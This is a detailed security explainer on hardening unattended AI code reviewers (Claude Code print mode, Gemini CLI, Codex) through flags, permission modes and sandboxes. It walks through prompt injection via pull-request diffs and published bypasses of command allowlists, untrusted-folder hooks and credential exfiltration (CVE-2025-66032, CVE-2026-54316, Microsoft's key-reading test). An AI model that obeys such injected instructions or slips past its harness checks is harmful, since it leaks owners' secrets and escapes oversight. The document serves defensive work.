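In a terminal session, a developer can have Claude Code ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With the flag `-p`, or `--print`, it takes one prompt, works until it has an answer, prints the answer and exits, so a script or workflow can run it with nobody present. The word "print" refers only to this output, and Anthropic says the mode uses the same tools and agent loop as an ordinary session.

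When nobody can answer a permission request, Claude Code denies the tool call and the run continues. An owner can connect a program to answer these requests instead. The run then waits for the program's answer, unless the owner adds `--permission-prompts none`, which makes Claude Code deny the requests and tell Claude not to retry them.

A `-p` run allows many calls without approval, so it is not a read-only mode. It starts in Manual mode unless a flag or settings file selects another. In Manual mode, Claude can read files in the working directory (the folder where the script starts it), delegate work to other agents, and run shell commands that Claude Code classes as read-only. Anthropic's list of these commands includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the read-only forms of `git`. A run with no flag except `-p` therefore has a limited shell, which probably explains how Guan's commands could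 run in Claude Code Security Review even though the action had pre-approved nothing.

In the invented date library, a comment in the diff contained an instruction for the reviewer to run a setup script. Under plain `-p`, Claude could read the script and its history, but any attempt to run it would fail because the script is not on the read-only list and nobody is there to approve it.

### How Claude Code decides on a call

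Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks each request:

1. **Hooks.** These are commands that a user or project has set to run at fixed points. A hook can refuse a call, but its approval doesn't override the next two steps.
2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, Claude Code refuses the call in every permission mode.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, the call needs an answer from a person or a connected program. In print mode with neither, Claude Code denies it.
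4. **The permission mode.** Some modes approve certain calls here, and one approves nearly all of them.
5. **Allow rules.** Claude Code approves calls that match a rule, along with those that never needed approval.
6. **The person, or the program answering for them.** With neither, Claude Code denies whatever is left.

A broad deny rule therefore overrides even a narrow allow rule. The harness enforces these rules. An instruction in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md never to run commands may change what Claude tries, but it doesn't change what Claude Code permits.

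The one exception to deny rules is a "mod", a plugin component that can take part in permission decisions. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. A workflow that uses an API key can meet both conditions, but the owner would have to install such a mod first.

### Pre-approving tools and removing them

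`--allowedTools` adds allow rules, which approve matching calls at the fifth step. Tools the owner leaves off the list stay available, and the permission mode determines what happens when Claude calls them. Anthropic directs users to `--tools` for restricting which tools are available.

An entry in `--allowedTools` can be narrow. For example, `Bash(git diff *)` covers shell commands that begin with `git diff`. An entry with only a tool's name covers every ordinary use of that tool. Claude can already read files in the working directory, so pre-approving `Read` mainly adds access to files outside it, which may include credentials. An owner who doesn't want that can leave `Read` off the list and turn on `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes the file tools reject paths outside the working directory in every mode.

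On a literal reading of Anthropic's documentation, shell commands such as `cat` can print files outside the working directory without approval unless the same setting is on. The setting doesn't protect credentials inside the directory, such as the repository token that Isbarov and colleagues found among the files copied by the standard checkout step.

`--tools` controls which built-in tools Claude has. `--tools ""` disables all of them, and `--tools "Read,Grep,Glob"` leaves file reading and two search tools. On macOS and Linux, the default set omits those search tools, so an owner who wants Claude to search without a shell needs to name them.

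The `--tools` flag does not affect tools that arrive through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as issue trackers and databases. A reviewer started with `--tools ""` could still have a tool that posts to the team's chat. The owner can remove every MCP tool with `--disallowedTools "mcp__*"`. The `--strict-mcp-config` flag skips the servers listed in project and user files and loads only those given on the command line.

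The `--disallowedTools` flag adds deny rules. A bare name such as `Bash` removes the tool, so Claude never sees it, while a rule such as `Bash(rm *)` keeps the shell and blocks only matching commands. Anthropic warns that the second kind of rule is not a security boundary, because there are other ways to start the same program.

### The empty list in openclaw-claude-bridge

The npm package openclaw-claude-bridge runs Claude Code for OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. Version 1.1.0 started Claude Code with `--allowed-tools ""`, an alternative spelling of the pre-approval flag. According to the package's documentation, this disabled all tools. But as GitHub's *GHSA-7853-GQQM-VCWX* (2026) explains, the empty list meant only that no tools were pre-approved. The shell, the editing tools and the web tool remained available.

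Claude's use of these tools depended on how print mode handled unapproved calls. The advisory called that behavior undocumented: Claude Code might deny the call, stop with an error or hang. A copy of Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* from before mid-June 2026 said that a run in `acceptEdits` mode would abort when Claude attempted an unapproved command. Anthropic now documents that Claude Code denies the call. If the bridge behaved that way, an injected instruction could have led Claude to read files and run read-only commands, but not to start other programs unless the user's own settings approved them. GitHub rated the flaw moderate and mentions no attack. The rating seems fair for the direct damage, although people who exposed the bridge to strangers' prompts were relying on a restriction that didn't exist.

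The maintainer changed the flag to `--tools ""` and renamed the matching environment variable from `CLAUDE_ALLOWED_TOOLS` to `CLAUDE_TOOLS`. The advisory's text gives 1.1.1 as the fixed version, but its database entry gives 2.0.0, and so does GitLab's *CVE-2026-39398* (2026). Neither source explains the difference, so it is safer to treat 2.0.0 as the fixed version.

Owners can misread other Claude Code settings in the same way. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` but never matches a search against it, because path restrictions on searching have to use the name `Read`. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect. An owner can catch some of these mistakes by checking which tools and MCP servers a run received. Claude Code lists them in an event near the start of its streamed JSON output, and a workflow could stop if the list contains a shell that the owner meant to remove.

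### What the permission modes allow

The permission mode, set with `--permission-mode`, determines how Claude Code handles tool calls that deny and ask rules have not already settled. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In `auto`, a second model (the classifier) reviews actions instead of a person. Interactive sessions now start in `auto` by default, but `-p` still starts in Manual.

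| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | Other calls in print mode |
|---|---|---|
| `default` (Manual) | Reads in the working directory, read-only commands, pre-approved calls | Denied unless a connected program approves |
| `dontAsk` | The same | Denied without consulting any program |
| `plan` | Reads and read-only commands, often also commands the classifier approves | File edits stay blocked |
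| `acceptEdits` | As in `default`, plus file edits and commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` in the working directory | As in `default` |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Deny rules still apply |

`dontAsk` and `default` behave almost identically when no person or program can answer permission prompts. Choosing `dontAsk` on the command line is still useful because it overrides any mode set in a settings file. A project's settings file can select `acceptEdits` for sessions started in a terminal, though Claude Code ignores `auto` and `bypassPermissions` in that file. If the owner leaves the mode unset on the command line, a contributor may be able to change it by editing the project's settings file.

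Anthropic suggests `plan` mode for code review. In this mode, Claude Code blocks the file-editing tools until somebody approves a plan, which can't happen in an unattended run. But shell commands outside the read-only list can still run if the classifier approves them, so part of the restriction depends on a model's judgement. Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier so that hostile text in a file can't influence it directly. That protection probably doesn't cover a diff piped in with the prompt, because the classifier sees the user's messages. `dontAsk` is stricter about shell commands because it never sends unapproved ones to the classifier.

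`acceptEdits` is meant for someone who will look at the edits afterwards. It is of little use to an AI reviewer that doesn't also propose fixes, and permission to edit can broaden a narrow permission to run commands. If Claude is allowed to edit test files and run the test suite, it can run any code it puts in a test.

Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` mode, which `--dangerously-skip-permissions` also selects, so adding `--allowedTools "Read"` does not limit the agent to reading. Anthropic warns that the mode gives no protection against prompt injection and recommends it only in isolated environments without internet access. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it is running in a recognised sandbox.

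### Project files that take effect before the model does

Tool restrictions do not cover everything Claude Code runs. Without further flags, `-p` loads the same context as an interactive session, including project instruction files, hooks and MCP servers. An interactive session first prompts the user to confirm that they trust the folder. Print mode skips this step and, according to Anthropic, runs the project's hooks and connects its MCP servers even in a folder the user has never trusted.

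A hook is a command that can run without the model calling a tool. If a workflow checks out a stranger's branch and starts `claude -p` in it, a hook in that branch can run on the runner even when the owner has removed every tool. Claude Code is stricter about permissions that come from the project. It ignores allow rules in the project's shared settings file until someone trusts the folder, so a stranger can't use that file to pre-approve the shell. This restriction offers little protection if the same file can start a command through a hook.

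`--bare` closes most of this gap. It skips hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins, MCP servers, saved memory and CLAUDE.md unless the owner passes them explicitly. Claude still has the shell, file-reading and file-editing tools, so an owner who wants a reviewer without tools also needs `--tools ""`.

Anthropic recommends `--bare` for scripts and has said since before mid-June 2026 that it will become the default for `-p`. It is still opt-in in the current flag reference, so a script that omits it loads the project's configuration.

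Some project settings still apply under `--bare`, including environment variables and certain helper commands for logging in to cloud services. Anthropic's fix is `--setting-sources user`, which stops Claude Code from reading the project's settings files and MCP server list. If the review needs only the diff, owners can avoid the problem more simply by never starting the reviewer inside a stranger's checkout.

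### The same diff under five configurations

If a review needs only the diff, Claude Code doesn't need shell access to fetch it. Anthropic's example scripts get the diff with an ordinary command such as `git diff main` or `gh pr diff`, then pipe it into Claude Code along with the prompt. The command finishes before the model sees the diff, so an instruction that a stranger put there can't change which command runs.

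Claude doesn't need a shell to read a diff that is piped to it, but the shell stays available, and Anthropic's examples don't turn it off. To review only the diff, an owner could run `gh pr diff 123 | claude -p "Review this change" --bare --setting-sources user --tools ""`. Claude Code accepts at most 10 MB of piped text. For a larger change, Anthropic suggests saving the text to a file and giving Claude the path. Claude then needs the file-reading tool.

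The table shows what happens with the date library's pull request under five configurations. In all five, a workflow pipes the diff to Claude and posts its answer as a public comment, no hooks or MCP servers load, the owner has blocked file reads outside the working directory, and no sandbox limits the shell. In the first four, no settings file pre-approves anything else.

| Configuration | Read | Run | Write | Send | What the review can check |
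|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools (`--tools ""`) | The prompt and diff | Nothing | Nothing | The posted answer | Mistakes visible in the changed lines |
| File reading and search (`--tools "Read,Grep,Glob"`) | Files in the working directory | Nothing | Nothing | The posted answer | Also callers, definitions and existing tests |
| Default tools with `dontAsk` | The same files | Read-only commands | Nothing | The posted answer | Also the project's history |
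| Shell pre-approved (`--allowedTools "Bash"`) | Anything the account can read through a program | Nearly any command | Anything the account can change through a program | The answer and network traffic | Also whether the code builds and passes its tests |
| Checks off (`bypassPermissions`) | The same | Nearly any command | The same, also through editing tools | The same, also through web tools | Little more than with the shell, though Claude can try out fixes more easily |

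In the first two rows, Claude Code enforces the limit by not offering the other tools. In the third, it has to decide correctly whether each command only reads. It has made mistakes in deciding this, so the third row is a weaker read-only mode than the second. In return, the reviewer gets only access to the history and some convenience. An owner could instead use the second row and pipe in the relevant history along with the diff.

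The setting in the fourth row changes the risk most, because an approved program can read, write and connect to the network without further approval from Claude Code. The setup script could run under this setting. A narrower approval reduces the risk less than it seems to. Anthropic's example for unattended runs uses `dontAsk` and pre-approves `Read` and a single command, `npm test`. Anthropic says this needs no isolation beyond what the runner provides.

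That is reasonable advice for a team testing its own code. But `npm test` runs whatever the checked-out `package.json` defines as its tests. If that code comes from a stranger's fork and the runner holds secrets, running the command completes a pwn request. The command is safer with only the project's own files checked out, but then it doesn't test the proposed change.

Changing from the settings in the fourth row to those in the fifth adds risk and improves the review very little. Claude can already build and test the code with the fourth row's settings. The fifth row adds any connected MCP tools, as well as editing and web tools, but Claude could already do most of what the editing and web tools do through the shell.

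None of these settings checks the reviewer's answer, so verdict manipulation remains possible in all five rows. In the rows where Claude Code denies calls, the streamed output lists them, so the owner can see some of what the reviewer attempted. An attempt to run a newly added setup script, for example, would deserve a maintainer's attention.

### Review scripts on a developer's own machine

Many of Anthropic's examples are meant for a developer's laptop, where someone might check a branch before pushing it or review a colleague's pull request. GitHub's rules on secrets don't apply there, and the machine isn't deleted after the review. The AI reviewer may also be able to reach the developer's own credentials. Anthropic's auto mode tries to keep sensitive local data out of commits and uploads, including SSH keys (used to log in to servers and code hosts), cloud credentials, browser profiles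 and shell history. One developer's account may have access to many projects, so stolen credentials could expose far more than the project under review.

In a local review, the script prints the answer in the developer's terminal, where a quoted key does much less harm than in a public comment. If Claude has no shell, web or MCP tools, and the script doesn't post the review anywhere, a stranger whose instructions Claude follows has no obvious way to receive a stolen key. If a shell is pre-approved, Claude could use it to send them the key.

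How a developer gets a pull request's changes matters more on a laptop than on a disposable runner. Someone who checks out a stranger's branch and runs `claude -p` there can start that branch's hooks under their own account. If they stay in their own copy of the main branch and pipe the output of `gh pr diff` into `claude -p`, Claude Code receives the stranger's configuration files as text in the diff and doesn't load them.

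The developer's own settings can also let a review do more than its script shows. When someone tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command or a website, it usually saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, so a review script run weeks later can inherit the approval. If the developer's user settings make `bypassPermissions` the default, the script will start in that mode unless it sets a different one. A script should therefore set its own mode and remove the tools it doesn't need, because an old allow rule can't restore a tool the script has removed.

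`--bare` is less convenient here than on a runner because it doesn't use a Claude subscription login. With Anthropic's own service, the developer has to supply an API key, usually in an environment variable. Guan's commands took a key from the same kind of place, so removing the shell becomes more important. `--safe-mode` keeps the normal login and skips hooks, MCP servers and CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic offers it for troubleshooting, and it leaves the built-in tools and permissions unchanged.

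For a local review that needs to read surrounding files, `--restricted` is a better fit. Anthropic designed it for running evaluations on shared machines. It removes the tools that run commands and the tool that fetches web pages, limits the file tools to the working directories, ignores user and project settings, and rejects `bypassPermissions`. The owner can restore a removed tool by naming it in `--tools`. Adding `--strict-mcp-config` keeps out MCP servers configured elsewhere.

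Restrictions also apply only to the run that sets them. Anthropic shows how to ask further questions after a review by adding `--continue`, which reloads the earlier conversation. If the first run had no tools but the follow-up has a shell, Claude can run commands with the untrusted text from the review still in its conversation. To have Claude fix what it found, a developer can instead start a new session and describe the problem in their own words. The review script can also add `--no-session-persistence` so that Claude Code doesn't save a conversation someone might later resume.

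## Claude Code and Gemini CLI: when lists of permitted commands failed

In print mode, Claude Code runs a shell command without anyone's approval if it classes the command as read-only, so it has to determine beforehand what the command will do. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found several ways to make it misclassify commands. They also found that Google's Gemini CLI, in one mode, ignored the operator's list of permitted commands.

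### Checking a command by its text

The harness receives a model's request to run a shell command as a line of text. It compares the line with patterns set by the vendor and the owner, and passes it to the shell if it is acceptable. The shell interprets the line only after this check. It replaces variables with their values and wildcards with file names, splits the result into a program and its arguments, and starts the program, which then interprets the arguments.

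For example, an owner might reasonably pre-approve every command that begins with `git diff`, which normally prints changes without altering anything. That would also permit `git diff --output=changes.txt`, which writes the changes to a file and replaces any existing file with that name. A pattern can exclude `--output`, but it cannot determine which file `cat $NOTES` will print, because the file name comes from the variable `NOTES` when the command runs and does not appear in the command's text.

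A harness can handle this uncertainty with a blocklist, which forbids the listed command forms and allows all others, or an allowlist, which allows only the listed forms. A blocklist has to include every dangerous option of every program it covers, including options added in later versions, and one omission may let a stranger run code. If an allowlist omits a harmless option, Claude Code asks for unnecessary approval or, in print mode, denies the call. That can be a nuisance in a review, but it doesn't endanger the runner.

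Many real lists are only partly allowlists. The rule `Bash(git diff *)` fixes the first two words of a command but permits anything after them, so a second check has to catch dangerous options.

An early version of Gemini CLI had a simpler flaw. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, the security company Tracebit found that the program checked only whether a line started with a command the user had approved, so a second command on the same line could run unchecked. Google fixed this in version 0.1.14, on 25 July 2025.

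### CVE-2025-66032: read-only commands that could start other programs

RyotaK, who also reported the failed permission check in Claude Code Action, began looking into Claude Code's command checks after the tool ran a command without approval. At the time, Claude Code approved programs such as `echo`, `sort` and `man` by default, because they normally only display text. It used a pattern for each program to exclude certain options.

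*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reports eight ways around these patterns. Some relied on options that Anthropic had overlooked, and others on differences between how Claude Code and the shell or program parsed the same line. In each case, a command that Claude Code had classed as read-only could run code chosen by an attacker.

An injected instruction could lead Claude to request a command that appeared to be read-only, and Claude Code would run it without asking. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a reliable attack required the ability to add untrusted content to Claude's context, the text the model is working from. A stranger who submits a diff to an AI code reviewer has that ability. An owner who had pre-approved nothing would have had little protection, because the flaw was in commands that needed no pre-approval.

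In Claude Code 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the flaws by replacing the blocklist with an allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) carries Anthropic's advisory of 3 December, in which the company told users on automatic updates that they already had the fix. Anyone who had pinned their workflow to an older version had to update it themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3.

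An allowlist still depends on the harness parsing each command correctly. Two other advisories describe mistakes in how Claude Code checked `sed`, a program that edits text from the command line. In OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), a command that passed the read-only check could write to any file on the machine. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) describes another way to bypass the restrictions on writing files, by combining `echo` and `sed`.

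### Novee's three rounds with Anthropic

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented three flaws in Claude Code Action. He found the second and third after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Novee builds AI agents that test computer systems by attacking them with their owners' permission. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested the vendors' own repositories with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration.

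The first flaw resembled those RyotaK had found. A git command passed 23 checks for injected commands, but git treated one of its arguments as a program to run. Anthropic responded by reducing the action's access to the shell.

Witts writes that Anthropic removed shell access, but Meged's second finding used read commands that still ran without approval. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, Anthropic shortened the list of approved shell commands, but Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands stayed in force, which likely explains the discrepancy. Some of those commands could read files outside the project's folder, where the runner held credentials.

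According to the same notes, Anthropic first replied that it had never meant the limit on where these commands could read to be a security barrier, but that it would want to hear about a way to steal data. Meged then showed that the workflow could publish what the commands had read, and Anthropic closed that output channel.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-54316, was in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool had a list of approved websites, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code approved every address on that site without asking, regardless of the owner's `--allowedTools` setting. An injected instruction could make Claude request files from an attacker's page there, and the site's public download counts could then reveal data that Claude had read.

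OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 as affected. It scores the flaw 6.0 on CVSS 4.0, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* scores it 9.1 on CVSS 3.1. Anthropic's advisory is dated 17 June, seven weeks before the talk. A reviewer limited to `--tools "Read,Grep,Glob"` would not have had the web tool, so this attack would have failed in every version that supports the setting.

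It is unclear how many projects had the same exposure. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* repeats Novee's count of more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, across all the products Novee tested. Neither Witts nor Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, explains how a stranger's issue got past that check, so a project that keeps the check may be less exposed than the demonstration suggests. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings were published.

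### Gemini CLI: a command list that had no effect

Claude Code's harness applied its patterns but produced the wrong result, whereas Gemini CLI did not apply the list it had. Google's official advisory, dated 24 April 2026, has a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible, and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory in full, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* gives its CVE number as CVE-2026-12537.

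Gemini CLI has a mode called `--yolo`, which approves tool calls automatically. Operators use it in workflows because nobody is there to approve each call. Google recommended combining automatic approval with a strict list of permitted commands when a workflow handled issues from strangers. But in `--yolo` mode Gemini CLI ignored the detailed entries in the user's settings file, so an operator who meant to permit only `echo`, which prints text, had permitted every shell command.

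An injected instruction could therefore run any program, even though the operator had followed Google's advice. If the Google workflow that Daelman attacked in December 2025 used this mode, its four-command limit may not have been enforced either. The attack would have worked with or without the limit, because it used a command on the list.

The advisory also describes a second failure that required no tool call. In an interactive session, Gemini CLI prompted the user to confirm that a folder was trusted before loading its configuration. When it ran unattended, it treated the folder as trusted automatically. If a workflow had checked out a stranger's pull request, the stranger could supply a configuration file whose environment variables led to code execution. PointGuard AI adds that this could happen before Gemini CLI's sandbox started, in which case neither the command list nor the sandbox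 would have prevented it.

The flaws affected all stable versions of Gemini CLI before 0.39.1, the preview version 0.40.0-preview.2, and versions of Google's GitHub action before 0.1.22. The action normally installs the latest Gemini CLI, but a workflow that names a version in `gemini_cli_version` keeps using that version until the operator changes it.

| Default | Before the fix | Since the fix | What operators had to do |
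|---|---|---|---|
| Folder trust with no person present | Gemini CLI trusted every folder and loaded its settings | It waits for the operator to declare the folder trusted | Work out whether strangers can influence the workflow, restrict it if they can, then set a trust variable |
| Command list in `--yolo` mode | Gemini CLI ignored the detailed entries | It applies them | Add the commands the job needs, because a job that relied on the old behaviour may fail silently |

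*Gemini CLI RCE, Workspace Trust and the CI/CD Agent Attack Surface*, by the security vendor Penligent, notes that the trust variable is `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the advisory but `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in Google's current guide for the action, so the name needs care. The difference is easy to check against Google's guide.

Setting the variable also brings back much of the old behaviour. According to Penligent, in an untrusted folder Gemini CLI ignores project settings, does not connect to MCP servers and stops approving tools automatically. Many workflows need automatic approval to function, which is probably why Google tells even operators who handle strangers' input to set the variable once they have restricted the workflow. But an operator who sets it only to fix a broken workflow, with a stranger's branch still checked out, restores the original danger.

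Google's new default is nonetheless stricter than that of Claude Code's print mode, which still runs hooks from untrusted folders.

Meged also found that Google's Gemini CLI did not fully keep credentials from the commands it ran. It removed secrets from the commands' environment, but Witts reports that the commands could still read those secrets from the program that had started them. The advisory does not describe a fix for this, though Witts writes that the vendors have patched everything Meged reported.

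### When the output of a read-only command is public

Meged argues more broadly that a harness checks a command too early. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes one component approving a command because it only reads, and another publishing the output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they let a stranger obtain a secret. He says a command whose output becomes public "isn't read-only in effect".

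This accurately describes AI code review, where the purpose of the job is to post the output. A "read-only" command won't damage the files it reads, but their contents may not stay confidential.

But the "read-only" label is inadequate only when the reviewer can access something that its audience should not see.

Meged wants harnesses to check again when another component uses the output. For a reviewer, the obvious way to do this is to scan each review for credentials before posting it. Such scans catch some leaks, but Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes research by the security company Apiiro in which two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, often missed passwords that were part of a shell command. The scanners look for known key formats, but a password can be an ordinary word.

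A scan of the finished review would have come too late for CVE-2026-54316, because the data could leave through web requests while Claude was still working. Limiting what the agent can read protects against leaks through both web requests and the review.

### Command lists as one layer

Meged told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole, and that Anthropic paid him in every round. But he objects that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat each as finished while the underlying weakness remains. He prefers Google's response, which changed the trust model. Google's two changes were also easier to define, since one made an existing list take effect and the other applied an existing trust check to unattended runs. Anthropic has no comparable setting that would predict what an arbitrary command will do.

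Command lists are still useful, although three rounds of fixes show that a determined specialist can keep finding gaps. After each fix, Meged had to find a new flaw, and an attacker would also need the model to follow the injected instruction. A list adds little overhead and blocks the many harmful commands that match no permitted pattern. But lists have failed too often for an owner to leave valuable credentials on the runner and rely on a list to protect them.

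People also make mistakes when maintaining these lists. Claude Code saves a developer's lasting approvals in a settings file that records each command in full, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories. Claude Code configures Git on the developer's machine to ignore the file, but that setting isn't copied to other machines with the project.

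*Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026), a Russian news report on the research, says that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, recommended auto mode over managing permission lists by hand. That may suit a developer tired of approval requests, but an unattended reviewer would depend on auto mode's classifier instead of a fixed rule.

In its 2025 response to Tracebit, Google said that lists were only one layer of protection. It told SC Media that its security model centred on several layers of sandboxing, and that users who ran without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. Tracebit replied that running without a sandbox was the default, so users who never changed that setting depended on the command check that had failed.

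## Codex and Claude Code: read-only limits set by the operating system

A command list fails when the harness incorrectly predicts what a command will do. A sandbox doesn't depend on that prediction, because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the program runs. A program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another machine. The kernel blocks any request outside those limits, regardless of why the model ran the command or whether the harness approved it.

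For example, a rule that allows `git diff` can also let through its `--output` option, which writes to a file. In a sandbox that forbids writing, git can still start with that option, but the kernel blocks it from creating the file. The same limits apply to any program that git or a test script starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

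### Codex on the command line

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and `codex exec` runs it unattended, as `claude -p` does for Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, `codex exec` uses a read-only sandbox by default. A separate approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for permission. For unattended read-only runs, OpenAI lists `--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never`.

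In this mode, Codex cannot change files, and its commands have no network access. It is less clear which commands it can run. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex "can only read files" with these settings, and *Sandbox* states that commands need approval. But OpenAI's sample output from a default `codex exec` run includes a shell command that lists a folder, so Codex seems to run at least some commands without approval and rely on the sandbox to contain them. The owner of the date library should assume that the stranger's setup script could start, but could not change files or send anything over the network.

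The limits on reading are much looser. OpenAI describes the sandbox as limiting writes and network access, and mentions restricted reading only as a special configuration. An owner should expect that Codex can open any file its account can.

Codex's web search is a separate tool, so blocking the network for commands doesn't turn it off. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Setting `web_search = "disabled"` turns search off for a reviewer that doesn't need it.

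On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox framework, with a profile for the chosen mode. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to start a program with a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp to filter the kinds of request the program can make to the kernel. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled substitute, and it prints a warning if that cannot set up the isolation either. The isolation can fail under the default security settings of Ubuntu 24.04 and in some containers. Before the review begins, a workflow could use `codex sandbox linux`, which runs a chosen command inside the sandbox, to confirm that a harmless write fails.

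A rule file can also allow some commands to run outside the sandbox. The `--ignore-rules` flag makes Codex skip both the user's and the project's rule files, which is sensible when the project folder contains a stranger's branch.

### Two settings called "read-only" in the Codex action

An owner who moves from `codex exec` to OpenAI's GitHub action may lose the read-only default. In October 2025, the action's README listed `workspace-write` as the default sandbox mode, and the review example in OpenAI's guide, *Codex GitHub Action*, selects that mode explicitly. In that mode, Codex can edit the project's files and run routine commands, with the network off. This suits a reviewer that runs tests, because many test suites write temporary files. A reviewer that only reads should have `sandbox: read-only`.

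The action protects the OpenAI key with a proxy, a separate program on the runner that passes Codex's requests to the model, so Codex doesn't need the key in its own settings. But a program with administrator rights can read the key from the proxy's memory, and the usual account on a GitHub runner can get those rights through `sudo`. The action's `safety-strategy` setting therefore defaults to `drop-sudo`, which removes that access for the rest of the job. An owner can also run Codex under a separate account with few rights.

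The `safety-strategy` setting also accepts `read-only`, which is easy to confuse with `sandbox: read-only`. Setting `safety-strategy: read-only` gives Codex a read-only sandbox but leaves administrator rights in place. OpenAI warns owners not to rely on it alone to protect secrets. Someone who chooses it because it sounds stricter gives up the default protection for the key. For a reviewer that only reads, `safety-strategy: drop-sudo` with `sandbox: read-only` is better.

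The proxy does not help if the owner also makes the key an environment variable for the whole job. OpenAI warns that any build script, test or installation step in that job can then read it. Some of these steps run before Codex starts, so they run outside its sandbox. According to the README's example, owners should install dependencies beforehand because the sandbox has no network. If a stranger's pull request changes what the installer runs, that code can execute with the runner's ordinary rights, however tightly the owner has restricted Codex.

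### Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell

Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but Anthropic built its sandbox mainly to let Claude run shell commands without constant approval. The sandbox covers Bash, the tool that runs those commands, and every program the commands start. The tools that read, edit and write files run in Claude Code's main process and follow its permission rules instead.

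In the version that Anthropic documented in June 2026, the user has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start because a package is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. That warning is easy to miss in an unattended workflow. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

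Claude Code's default limits let a sandboxed command write anywhere in the working directory, so the tool is not read-only. The command can also read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and it inherits the main process's environment variables. An owner can forbid particular reads and writes with `denyRead` and `denyWrite`, and can set `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to remove Anthropic and cloud credentials from the command's environment.

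Turning on Claude Code's sandbox can let more commands run. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code approves almost any command it can sandbox, regardless of the permission mode. Claude Code would deny the date library's setup script under plain `-p`, but with auto-allow on, the script would run and could change the project's files, though not files elsewhere on the machine. Deny rules still apply, so an owner can block the shell entirely.

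When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. The ordinary permission rules apply to the retry. In print mode, Claude Code would normally deny it, but if the owner has pre-approved all shell commands, that rule would presumably approve the retry too. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents retries outside the sandbox.

Claude Code routes network traffic from commands through a proxy that permits only approved sites. The proxy checks the site's name but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a broad site such as `github.com` can let an attacker send data out.

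| | Codex's read-only sandbox | Claude Code's sandbox with default limits |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes in `codex exec`; the GitHub action needs a setting | No |
| What it covers | Commands, the programs they start and Codex's own file operations | Commands and the programs they start |
| Writing | Nowhere | The working directory |
| Reading | No general limit documented | Almost the whole computer |
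| Network for commands | Off | Approved sites |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Codex tries a substitute, then warns | Claude Code warns and runs commands without it |

### Microsoft's finding: the file-reading tool

In Microsoft's test, the sandbox covered the shell but not the file-reading tool. Claude Code Action automatically removed credentials from the environment of shell commands when people without write access could trigger a workflow. If an injected instruction had made Claude look for the Anthropic key in that environment, Claude would not have found it.

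The file-reading tool ran in the main process, which had the key it needed to call the model. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. In Microsoft's test workflow, an instruction placed in the kind of text a stranger can submit led Claude to open that file for the main process, and the tool returned the key. The permission check had approved the read, and the sandbox could not block it because the tool ran outside the sandbox.

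The researchers also got around Claude's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's scanner for known key formats. An attacker could then have sent the key out in a web request, a comment or, with some settings, the workflow's log. Anyone can read a public project's workflow file to see which of these routes are available.

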